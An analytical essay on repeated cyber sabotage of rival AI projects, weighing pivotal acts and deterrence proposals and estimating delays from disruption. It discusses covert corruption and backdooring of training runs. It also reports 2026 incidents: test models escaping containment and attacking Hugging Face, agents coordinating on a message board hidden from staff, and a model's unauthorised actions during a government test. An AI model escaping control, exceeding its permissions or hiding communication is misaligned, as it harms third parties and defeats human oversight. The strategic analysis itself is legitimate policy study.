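# Repeated cyber sabotage of a rival's AI development: why stopping a rival would take a campaign and not a single act

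## A single decisive act, a sustained campaign and a shared process

Cyber sabotage of AI development is the use of computer attacks to stop or degrade another party's work on an AI system. The attacker and the rival may each be a state or a company. Strategists discuss it mainly as a way to keep a rival from building an AI so capable that it would endanger everybody else. If each successful attack, or disruption, delays the rival by only weeks, one will not stop the project, and the attacker has to strike repeatedly. A campaign is a connected series of attacks by one attacker with a single aim. Unlike a single attack, it gives the rival time to respond and has no obvious end.

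Two earlier discussions are relevant to such campaigns. One is a debate among AI safety researchers about whether a single actor should try to save the world with one act. The other is a 2025 proposal for states to use the threat of sabotage to deter each other's bids for AI dominance.

### Why anyone would want to stop a rival

The case for stopping a rival starts from what the rival might build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all of it. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They think developers are on track to build superintelligence with little understanding of how it works and no robust way to steer it, and that human extinction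 is the default result. If they are right, the builder's nationality and intentions hardly matter, and a careless ally is as dangerous as an enemy.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also warn that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them. Some of those weapons might locate nuclear submarines or intercept missiles, which would leave other states with no deterrent. Other governments therefore face a threat to their survival whether the state that builds a superintelligence keeps control of it or loses it.

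Both fears are strongest about what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Critics point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The same reasoning explains why anyone would bother with sabotage that delays a rival by only months, which would be a nuisance in most industries.

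Stopping one rival may not be enough, though. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He argues that restraint among the leaders only postpones the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. By the same reasoning, a campaign that held back one leader would also only postpone it.

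### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and his demand for something more final than postponement fits a plan that MIRI (2017) developed by working backwards from a good future. To choose its long-run future well, humanity would need a stable period in which to think and solve the remaining technical problems. It would first have to end the acute risk period, the years in which somebody's AGI could cause an existential catastrophe and everyone must respond under time pressure. MIRI put this step first because it expected irreversible decisions made in a hurry to turn out catastrophically. It thought the period would most likely be ended by a trustworthy project with a technological edge, using an AI with only the capabilities needed to carry out a small set of engineering tasks.

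A pivotal act is one large action by one actor that is enough to move the world off a path to AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI systems. He does not advocate this but offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, and he admits he chose an example he could disown when readers took offence.

His test is whether the action would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. The interval he gives varies from six months to three years, but the problem is always that a competitor catches up. A developer who builds a harmless AI fails the test, because the next developer may build a harmful one. He thinks a campaign to improve public debate also fails. From this he concludes that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that anything strong enough to keep every other AGI from coming into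 existence is dangerous to attempt.

Researchers who use the term "pivotal act" deliberately keep it narrow. In one of their illustrations, a dealer deals from a deck containing a few aces until one appears. Red aces stand for superintelligences that turn out well, and black aces for those that turn out badly. A card that turned most of the remaining aces red would be pivotal, but one that slowed the dealer by one per cent would not. A cyberattack that delays a rival by a few weeks is like the card that slows the dealer. Twenty such attacks would add more delay without changing which aces are in the deck.

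Even the GPU example does not clearly show that a single act would be enough. In online debate about pivotal acts in 2022, one sceptic said that governments would rebuild the chip factories and carry on, in a more combative world than before. A defender of the idea agreed that melting the chips would not qualify as a pivotal act without some way to stop anyone from making new ones, which is most of the difficulty.

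### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The 2025 proposal has a more modest aim. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that any great power would act if another approached superintelligence, and that large AI projects are hard to protect. A state that begins a bid for dominance should therefore expect a rival to disable its project before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of the great powers' current situation and partly as a regime that governments should maintain.

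They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

- Espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building and how far along it is.
- Covert sabotage, which degrades a training run or makes hardware fail more often. The finished system disappoints, and the rival may blame bad luck, because training runs are unpredictable anyway.
- Overt cyberattack, which visibly halts work at a data centre or cuts its power.
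- Physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that feed them. The three proponents think these are probably unnecessary.
- Broader hostilities, including threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can answer a first strike with a ruinous second one. Hendrycks and Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, stress that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on preemption, in which a state disrupts a project when it perceives an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked it. They also say that MAIM can work without attribution (knowing who carried out an attack), because a developer who expects sabotage from somebody has reason enough to hold back. This is in tension with their suggestion that early, milder attacks should communicate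 a state's discomfort, since a message works better when the recipient knows who sent it. They also want less from MAIM than nuclear deterrence has delivered, because it needs to last only some years, until states can move to something they can verify.

A less discussed difference is that the planner of a cyber disruption must decide how often to repeat it if the rival recovers, which a planner of nuclear retaliation never had to do. Each step on the escalation ladder is harsher than the last, but a campaign might stay on the same rung for years. Whether it can stay there matters a great deal, because the higher rungs are much worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of ballistic strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

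Barnett and Scher describe a similar scenario, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They think it would slow AI development and require little cooperation, but they worry about escalation and doubt its stability. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as moderate. The arrangement would require security strong enough to keep model files from terrorists and thieves but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage projects. They prefer an international "Off Switch", a shared technical and legal capacity to halt dangerous AI work, which they rate low on both risks but consider difficult to implement.

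### Critch's objection and the pivotal process

The main criticism of pivotal acts also reflects a preference for shared control over unilateral force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch addressed people who think the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. His list of forcible methods begins with cyber sabotage and includes threats that make competitors stop "or else". He objects to the act itself, and he also argues that a team does harm for years beforehand merely by intending it.

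The team has to hire people who can tolerate a highly adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Such people struggle to collaborate in good faith, and neighbouring institutions avoid them. As the team grows and staff come and go, members start to suspect colleagues with conventional opinions of disloyalty to the plan. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it fast, before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. Departing staff tell other developers about the plan, and those developers race harder and take more risks because they fear for their property and even their physical safety.

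Critch accepts the plan's two premises, that badly aligned AGI could cause human extinction and that one project will probably build it if the world lets them all keep running. He denies that the leading team therefore has to stop the others. In his view, a lab will have surprising capabilities well before it has AGI, and it can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who can then help bring in regulation. He even wants humanity to develop tools for destroying AI hardware in emergencies, such as "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely", but he objects to AGI developers planning to build those tools themselves.

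So his argument only partly applies to sabotage by states. Intelligence agencies already employ people for adversarial work, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that preparing disruptions against rivals is part of a cyber command's ordinary mandate. His points about fear and racing still apply, and a campaign makes both problems worse because a rival that has been attacked repeatedly no longer has to guess at the attacker's intentions.

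Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many actors each bring about part of an equally large change. He imagines an "AI immune system" consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that physically disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. The same system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately built and installed the parts. Critch thinks the shared version is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier, because nobody alarms others by preparing to remake the world alone, and nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He does not predict that it will succeed.

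Yudkowsky answered that the immune system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would watch every computer on Earth, and what they would do to a country that refused. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are. He thought it was obviously impossible for humanity at large to hold hardware-destroying tools for emergencies, and suggested that Critch first try something easier, such as getting the world to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Critch conceded that, as an outside observer, he might bet on Yudkowsky being right, but he still thought it unproductive to give up on mainstream institutions.

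Another commenter worried that extra steps, layers and actors would obscure which part of a plan was supposed to make it succeed, and that each would add a point of failure. The same commenter argued that a lab that renounces pivotal acts may become safer in the sense of being less likely to cause a catastrophe, but no less likely to die in one. Similarly, when American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the chance that a test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did far more harm. A critic of pivotal acts replied that the concept leads people to overlook small changes that might together shift the equilibrium. The first commenter gave processes a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being what saves the future, and the critic gave about the same chance to acts planned as pivotal.

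The disagreement is mostly about how far anyone can persuade institutions, so arguing about definitions will not settle much. A reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* remarked that people who expect to persuade the United Nations are seldom the ones who favour unilateral acts, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Events can change opinions a little. A commenter who had pressed the gain-of-function comparison softened their position somewhat about a year later, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI capabilities work, though no ban was in sight.

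### Spread over actors, or spread over time

None of these people was arguing about campaigns. A pivotal process involves many actors, but a single actor may run a sabotage campaign over time, picking the target, judging the danger and deciding when to strike. Such a campaign can therefore be unilateral, like a pivotal act, without being final.

Only one of Critch's two reasons for preferring a process applies to a campaign. Because a campaign happens piecemeal, the attacker can watch what each disruption does and adjust or stop, which is a real advantage over an irrevocable act. But it has none of the benefit he expects from sharing the work. One government has still appointed itself to decide for everybody, and each new attack reminds the other governments of that.

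A campaign that holds back every dangerous project passes Yudkowsky's test while it lasts, but fails soon after it ends. The attacker also has to keep succeeding against people who are watching. Yudkowsky notes in *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. He was writing about how to train an AI for such a task, but the point also seems to apply to an attacker making a twentieth attempt.

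The complaint about points of failure also applies to a campaign, though it was aimed at the many-actor process. If a plan needs twenty attacks to succeed, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance, all twenty will succeed only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times). A campaign with some slack could survive a few misses, so this figure counts only against plans without any.

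A campaign could more plausibly hold a rival back until something else removes the danger, such as a verified agreement or a solution to the alignment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for roughly this when they speak of forestalling superintelligence for some years. This is very different from MIRI's stable period, which was supposed to free people from deciding under time pressure, because states that sabotage each other every few weeks are still under that pressure. At best, the campaign makes the acute risk period longer and less deadly.

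### Four test cases

The definitions look clean until somebody applies them. Four cases show where they hold.

| Case | Who decides, and how often | What happens if the attacker stops | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack with permanent effect | One state, once | The effect remains | Pivotal act, if it covers every dangerous project |
| Twenty small attacks | One state, twenty times | The rival recovers | Campaign |
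| Attacks shared out under an agreement | Many states, each for its part | The other states can continue | Pivotal process, if the change is large enough |
| Launch of an automated system that keeps attacking | One state, once | The attacks go on, unless someone can recall the system | Act by decision, campaign by mechanism |

A single attack with permanent effect is the easiest case to classify but the hardest to find in practice. To be permanent, it would have to prevent the rival from rebuilding and everyone else from developing the same technology. An attack that ruined one company for good, while five others were two years behind, would be decisive against that company, but the others would continue the same development.

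The two main writers, Critch and Yudkowsky, would judge a campaign of twenty small attacks by one state differently. Critch cares whether the whole change comes from a single agent-like entity, so he would have to group the campaign with pivotal acts. Yudkowsky cares about the result, so he would want to know what happens after the twentieth attack. Unless the danger has passed for some other reason, the attacker then has to plan a twenty-first. The attacks therefore don't add up to one act in the way that twenty instalments add up to one purchase, which is complete after the last payment.

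Attacks shared among many states come closest to Critch's process, and both camps of strategists have a version. Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches as a multilateral form of sabotage, and Barnett and Scher's Off Switch would enforce an international halt. Disabling a state's project is enforcement if that state accepted the rules and broke them. If a coalition disables the project of a state that never signed, only the attackers share in the decision, and Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse remains unanswered. The sharing can also be nominal. If nineteen governments sign a statement but one carries out every attack, that government can still end the effort alone.

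MAIM without an agreement fits none of the four rows, because several states could each decide to attack on their own judgement. A project is at risk once any one of them finds it intolerable. In practice, the most alarmed state able to attack would set the threshold for everyone.

The automated system is the hardest case. One participant in the 2022 discussion suggested a physical version, tiny machines that destroy GPUs, resist eradication and otherwise do very little. Another doubted it would work for long, because people would design chips that fell outside the machines' definition of a GPU. A cyber version has the same weakness, because the rival changes its systems. The attacking software has to adapt without help, and software that can do this comes closer to the kind of AI that Yudkowsky says nobody can treat as safe merely because it is weak. Operators who have to keep repairing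 and redirecting the software are still running a campaign, with better tools, but if it can run without them, they may be unable to call it off when the rival agrees to stop.

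## How long one cyber disruption sets an AI project back

The case for a campaign rests on the premise that one successful cyberattack costs a rival only weeks. That is vague as it stands, because an attack can cost a rival several things that differ greatly in size:

- Downtime is how long the machines stand idle.
- Work lost is how much finished work the rival has to do again.
- Delay is how much later the rival reaches the capability it is working towards.
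- Change in the lead is how far the attack moves the two projects relative to each other, which depends on the attacker's own costs as well as the rival's.

Suppose an attack shuts a rival's largest data centre for two weeks, in the middle of a training run that the whole project is waiting for. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so the rival loses only one day of training. Its researchers keep working on smaller machines, and during the outage they find an improvement that shortens the rest of the run by six days. The delay is 14 + 1 − 6 = 9 days. If diverting engineers and computers to the attack set the attacker's own AI project back four days, it has gained only five days on the rival.

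If the project was instead waiting for a research result that the smaller machines could deliver, the large ones can stand idle for two weeks without delaying the project, and the attacker has fallen four days further behind. A hidden fault delays the project while hardly stopping the machines. If the rival discovers one after 40 days of training and needs ten more days to trace it, the project has lost 50 days.

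| Case (all figures in days) | Downtime | Work lost | Delay | Attacker's gain in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage while the project waits for the large run | 14 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Same outage while it waits for a research result | 14 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Hidden fault that the rival finds after 40 days | 10 | 40 | 50 | 46 |

An attacker who fears losing a race cares about the last column, while one who fears superintelligence no matter who builds it cares about delaying whichever project would build it first.

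### Why recovery might take only weeks

In online debate about *Superintelligence Strategy*, one critic wrote that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than "days to weeks". The critic argued that dozens of major data-centre campuses are spread across several fairly independent companies, and that AI-developed defences would quickly catch up with AI-developed attacks. The critic gave no cases or measurements, so the estimate is an informed guess. Another participant replied that a state afraid for its survival would not confine itself to cyberattacks. That may be true, but it does not make the effects of a cyberattack last longer.

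David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers would probably notice interference long before a training run finished, because they track the model's performance closely, and could then go back to the last good copy. He concludes that an attack that destroys hardware would probably only slow a rival down. The rival's chips may be of several designs and belong to several operators, so somebody would probably notice the attack and stop it before it reached them all, if necessary by switching off the power.

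Both arguments have limits. Going back to a saved copy works only if the copy is older than the damage, so recovery time depends on how quickly the damage is detected. Having many data centres protects a country's total computing power better than it protects a particular training run. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a single site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An attack on that site would have interrupted the run however many other data centres existed. The run could have resumed elsewhere only if OpenAI had found enough free chips.

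### Interruptions at AI companies in 2026

The closest thing to a test of these arguments came by accident on the weekend of 11 July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, before it knew who was responsible. Full recovery takes longer than containment, though, and when Hugging Face published its disclosure it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

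The effect on OpenAI lasted longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had stopped parts of its training for two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, were still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work had continued. Much as in the invented example above, a single figure for downtime would be of little use, because the outage lasted two weeks for some work, longer for the largest runs and did not affect much of the rest.

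OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the pause, to a limited set of organisations at first. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, suggested to reporters that the model might mark the arrival of AGI. OpenAI already had a version of Astra to assess by early August, so the runs it stopped were probably meant for later models. Any delay would show up in those models, so Astra's release does not show that the pause had little effect. The pause had more than one cause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the interruption the attack caused.

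Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. When two competitors both stop, the lead between them changes only by the difference between their delays. Any developer that kept training during the pauses gained on both.

Other attackers in 2026 were outsiders who wanted money. The Center for AI Safety newsletter *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill* describes a wave of attacks on the software that AI companies depend on. Hackers stole private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a person familiar with the matter said Mercor had paid a ransom. Attackers in the same wave also planted backdoors (hidden ways back in) on developers' computers. Google's threat analysts linked one of the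 largest attacks to North Korea.

None of these incidents was a state's attempt to slow a rival's AI project, and the pauses are weak evidence of how long the disruption from such an attack would last. OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to stop and restart, while a victim of sabotage would have the harder task of finding damage that the attacker had hidden. But a government in a race might restart sooner than a company that had paused for safety. The thefts show that outsiders can get into the industry's systems, as a saboteur would need to, but a thief usually has no reason to damage them. Successful covert sabotage might not appear in any list of incidents.

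### How one disruption could cost months

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that much longer delays are possible because the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them "for months or years". They do not say that a cyberattack alone could do this, and a powerful state could also use export bans or a naval blockade. Even if its supply were blocked, a rival could keep using the chips it had already installed.

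In a simulation of missile strikes on the American and Chinese AI industries, strikes on chip factories caused, at best, nearly ten times as much delay as strikes on the largest data centres. But they worked well only if they came early, before the rival had installed most of the chips it needed. An attacker who wanted the longest delay would therefore have to act while there was still little evidence that the rival was close to anything dangerous.

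A rival might also lose confidence in models it has already built. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely say that it had. The United States might then be unable to trust its models for sensitive purposes, including military ones. Even a false claim could have some of this effect, because it is hard to prove that a model contains no hidden flaw.

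This is a delay in using a capability, and it delays the capability itself only if the rival also stops using the suspect models for research. A government that believed it was about to lose the race might use them anyway. Delaney does not estimate how long the distrust would last. He does think it about 60 per cent likely that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months if it expected to be disempowered. But the attacks on his list range from hacking to nuclear detonations, so this estimate is weak evidence about cyberattacks alone.

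Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, and had restricted researchers' access to it. The company distrusted the prototype because of what it had done, not because anyone had tampered with it. Even so, OpenAI lost the use of work it had already paid for, and restoring a saved copy would not have made the company trust the model again.

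Precautions may delay a project more than the attack that prompts them. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a rival under threat has to devote resources to protecting its project even if nobody attacks. Forlini reported that OpenAI expected its new safeguards to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 per cent. If that increase applied to an entire 100-day run, and the company had no spare machines, the run would take 20 days longer. That delay would be longer than the two-week pause and would recur with every run. Twenty days is an upper bound, because the increase applies to only part of the work. The safeguards would also make a second attack harder.

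### The AI 2027 estimates

AI 2027 is a scenario in which a leading American AI company races a Chinese one. Its supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), gives the most detailed numerical estimates of how far each side could slow the other. The forecasts date from April 2025 and follow the branch of the scenario in which both sides race.

Dean starts from a research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with the help of AI systems than without it. Sabotage success is the percentage of the rise in the other side's multiplier that the attacker prevents from one period to the next. Dean puts it below 1 per cent for both sides in 2024 and 2025, and then has it rise:

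| Date | Slowdown of the Chinese project | Slowdown of the American project |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% |

The figures are rougher than they look. To illustrate the definition, Dean says that Chinese sabotage lowers the American multiplier in August 2027 to 25, from the 27.78 it would otherwise have been. That is a 10 per cent cut in the multiplier, but the table gives 3 per cent for Chinese sabotage in that month. Dean may have used the figure for the other side by mistake.

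Even the 40 per cent slowdown would not come close to halting the Chinese project. In December 2027 the project would have a multiplier of 200, compared with the roughly 330 it might have had without sabotage. At 200 it would still do a year's worth of ordinary research in under two days. If research speed otherwise stayed constant, 30 days of work would take 50 days with a 40 per cent slowdown and just under 32 days with a 5 per cent slowdown.

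These percentages describe a sustained effort that both governments treat as a priority, not the effect of one attack. Dean's only estimate for a single disruption is that a lasting bug could trouble the other side's progress "for weeks or months". This is why both sides in the scenario first try to stay hidden. They become more blatant later, when relations are so bad that secrecy matters less.

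The jump from 10 to 40 per cent depends on the American side's AI becoming much better at hacking. Dean measures hacking ability by the longest task an AI can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a top team of five people would need. In the scenario, the American system can handle tasks four times as long as the Chinese one can in August 2027, and fifty times as long by December. Dean had also asked ten participants in an AI security session how large this advantage would need to be for sabotage to extend the American lead by a month within three months. Their answer was about 23 times. The 40 per cent is therefore a guess that assumes a very large American advantage and is informed by a very small poll. Dean also expects AI agents on each side to keep finding and repairing weaknesses, and tentatively expects defence to have the advantage by the end of 2028.

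Dean's figures for December 2026 are so small that an outsider could not distinguish them from the ordinary ups and downs of research, so nobody can yet check this part of the forecast. Strategy games offer it general support. In two tabletop exercises described in MIRI's essay, one based on AI 2027, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other in secret, and both projects kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits that the sample is limited. The results also depend on what the organisers believe sabotage can do.

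### Interruption, hidden corruption and destroyed hardware

The best estimate of the delay from a visible interruption is weeks. The rival knows at once that something is wrong and can restart from a recent copy, so the delay is seldom much longer than the downtime. The main exception is a rival that suspects the intruder is still inside and keeps its most valuable runs switched off until it is sure the intruder is gone.

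Hidden corruption could last much longer, but the more a fault harms a model, the sooner developers who watch its performance will notice. A fault that wastes 5 per cent of the training effort and goes unnoticed for 100 days sets the rival back five days, as does one that wastes half the effort and that the rival finds after ten days. To set the rival back by months, a fault would have to do serious harm without affecting anything the developers measure, or leave them unsure which of their models they could still trust.

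It is uncertain how long a fault could stay hidden. OpenAI staff said that for months before the July attack, the company's AI agents had left one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. The agents belonged to OpenAI and had no need to damage a training run, so this does not refute Abecassis's point about performance. But it shows that a leading developer can overlook a lot of activity inside its own systems. OpenAI has since required staff to pause a run if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. It has in effect accepted more short interruptions to reduce the risk that a fault stays hidden for a long time.

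Destroyed hardware is the hardest damage to repair, because nobody can restore a chip from a backup. Cyberattacks have occasionally destroyed equipment, as the Stuxnet worm did in Iran. The delay to an AI project would depend on how quickly the rival could replace its chips or borrow others. In the simulation of missile strikes, destroying even 90 per cent of a country's AI chips had little lasting effect if the country was determined to keep racing, because so much new computing power arrives every year. No strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, and a cyberattack would probably destroy far less. The simulated governments could also give the leading project chips taken from other companies, which almost cancelled the effect of some much larger strikes. After some of the weaker ones, the leading project had more computing power than it would have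 had without an attack.

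## How often attacks must come to slow or stop a rival

If one disruption delays a rival by only weeks, a campaign's effect depends largely on its tempo, meaning how often disruptions succeed. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how tempo and effect are related.

Suppose each disruption stops the rival's work for *d* weeks and a new one starts every *t* weeks, with *t* at least as long as *d* so that the stoppages don't overlap. The rival then works for *t* − *d* weeks out of every *t*, which is 1 − *d*/*t* of its normal speed. If three-week disruptions start every 12 weeks, the rival runs at 75 per cent, and a project with 26 weeks of work left takes about 35 weeks. It takes exactly 35 weeks if the first attack comes on the first day, but only 32 if the first attack comes nine weeks in, because the rival finishes just before the third attack is due.

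| Weeks between attacks (*d* = 3) | Successes per year | Rival's speed | Time to finish 26 weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1 | 94% | 28 weeks |
| 26 | 2 | 88% | 29 weeks |
| 12 | about 4 | 75% | 35 weeks |
| 6 | about 9 | 50% | 52 weeks |
| 4 | 13 | 25% | 104 weeks |
| 3 | about 17 | 0% | never |

Additional attacks delay a rival much more when attacks are already frequent. Going from four successful attacks a year to nine adds 17 weeks to the rival's schedule, and going from nine to thirteen adds another 52. An attacker who strikes once or twice a year risks exposure each time but achieves very little.

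A complete halt requires *t* = *d*, so each attack has to succeed just as the rival recovers from the last one. That takes about 17 successful attacks a year. If one in five attempts at this rate failed, the rival would run at 20 per cent of normal speed and need 130 weeks to finish. That delay might be enough for an attacker who only wanted time to negotiate.

These figures are for one project. Halting four independent projects would take about 69 successes a year, or one every five days. If each operation took six months to prepare, the attacker would need about 35 in preparation at any time. Attacking only the leader takes less effort, but it may put the second-place project in the lead. A rival that retaliates with its own sabotage would also slow the attacker's work.

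### A rival that learns

So far we have assumed that the seventeenth attack works as well as the first. This is unlikely, because after each attack the rival can repair the weakness, keep better backups and move work to other sites. If the first attack causes a delay *d*, and each later attack causes only a fraction *r* of the delay before it, the delays are *d*, *dr*, *dr*² and so on. Their total never exceeds *d*/(1 − *r*), however many attacks there are.

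With *d* = 3 and *r* = 0.8, the limit on total delay is 15 weeks. The first five attacks cause 10 weeks of delay, the first ten cause 13.4, and the first twenty cause 14.8. The twentieth attack delays the rival by about seven hours. If the rival learned nothing from the attacks, the same twenty would delay it by 60 weeks.

The limit is very sensitive to *r*. It is six weeks if *r* is 0.5 and 60 weeks if *r* is 0.95, and there is no good estimate of *r* for an AI project. The limit also assumes that the attacker keeps using methods the rival has learned to resist. An attacker who finds a new route in can start again at full effect. If that happens after every fifth attack, each route yields about 10 weeks of delay, an average of two weeks per attack, and the total has no ceiling. A complete halt would then take about 26 successful attacks and five new routes a year.

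*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes a similar boundary in a formal model that treats software flaws as a queue, which grows as new flaws appear and shrinks as defenders patch them. The expected total number of successful attacks stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and their repair. A defender who patches quickly but finds flaws slowly can therefore still fall behind.

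An attacker may find new routes through newly discovered flaws or through targets the rival has neglected. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a wargame that the Washington think tank ran in July 2026, with members of Congress playing the United States and an AI agent playing China. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. The agent began with West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. When the American team protected the main transport nodes, the agent attacked the ports again and also attacked the software and IT services that connect shippers with their customers. In the last round, it attacked undefended AI logistics tools and corrupted the data people used to make decisions.

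The defenders adapted after every round but always left something exposed. The rules made this likely, because the defenders had too few tokens to cover all ten targets. A national transport system also has more places to attack than a project waiting for a single training run, so *r* might fall faster against an AI project.

One attack on a shared supplier can affect several projects. Mercor, the data supplier that thieves broke into, served both OpenAI and Anthropic. If every attack on a shared supplier stopped all four projects in the example above, the attacker would need 17 successes a year instead of 69. But the attacker's own developers might use the same supplier.

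### Repeated takedowns of attack-for-hire websites

The best measurements of repeated disruption of the same target come from police action against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a victim with traffic until it goes offline. Police have seized booter sites repeatedly, and researchers can count the attacks before and after the seizures.

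Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, collected by decoy machines that booters had unknowingly recruited into their attacks. They modelled the trend and seasonal pattern, looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions, and matched those periods to police actions and other events. They had no control group, so they are cautious about cause and effect, but the booters' self-reported totals fell at the same times.

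In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and seized 15 web addresses, which took seven booters offline. Attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. Closing a section of HackForums where booters advertised reduced attacks slightly less, but for longer. Removing Webstresser, then the biggest booter, made a difference for only three weeks. During that time attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in reprisal against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

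*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to four sets of attack data around two later waves of seizures. In December 2022 police seized 48 services, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized 11, nine of which they had already seized in December.

The last column below shows the fall in attacks multiplied by how long it lasted, which equals the number of weeks of complete stoppage that would have had the same effect.

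| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Equivalent full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| Seizure of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| Seizure of 48 services, December 2022 | 20–40% | at most about 6 weeks | at most 2.4 weeks |
| Seizure of 11 services, May 2023 | no significant fall | – | – |

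Even the figure for December 2022 may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

Individual services recovered much faster than the market did. Of the 48 seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May came back, in a median of 42 hours. But once operators had registered a new address, they got the site running in a median of two hours, compared with eight in December. Some operators had prepared in advance. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019) found that three days after the 2018 seizures, one booter was among the world's million most popular websites, at an address registered six months earlier and not used until then.

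The May operation was much smaller than the December one and was aimed mostly at operators who had already shown that they would come back, so the two operations don't establish that *r* was close to zero between them. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may remove only weakly committed operators, which would make a second wave less effective even if nobody had learned anything. The comparison between 2018 and 2022 doesn't show a steep decline either, since the 2022 operation was larger and its effect was only somewhat shorter.

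A state AI project would probably be harder to repair than a booter. A booter's operator can replace a web address within hours, but a government cannot replace a building full of advanced chips that quickly. American companies that hosted the sites or registered their addresses also helped the police seize them, whereas a foreign saboteur would have to break in every time.

However, 23 of the 48 services seized in December 2022 never returned, and some of their operators wrote that the business had become too risky. A government that thinks its survival depends on AI is unlikely to give up because of the risk, and it can pay for better security and spare capacity.

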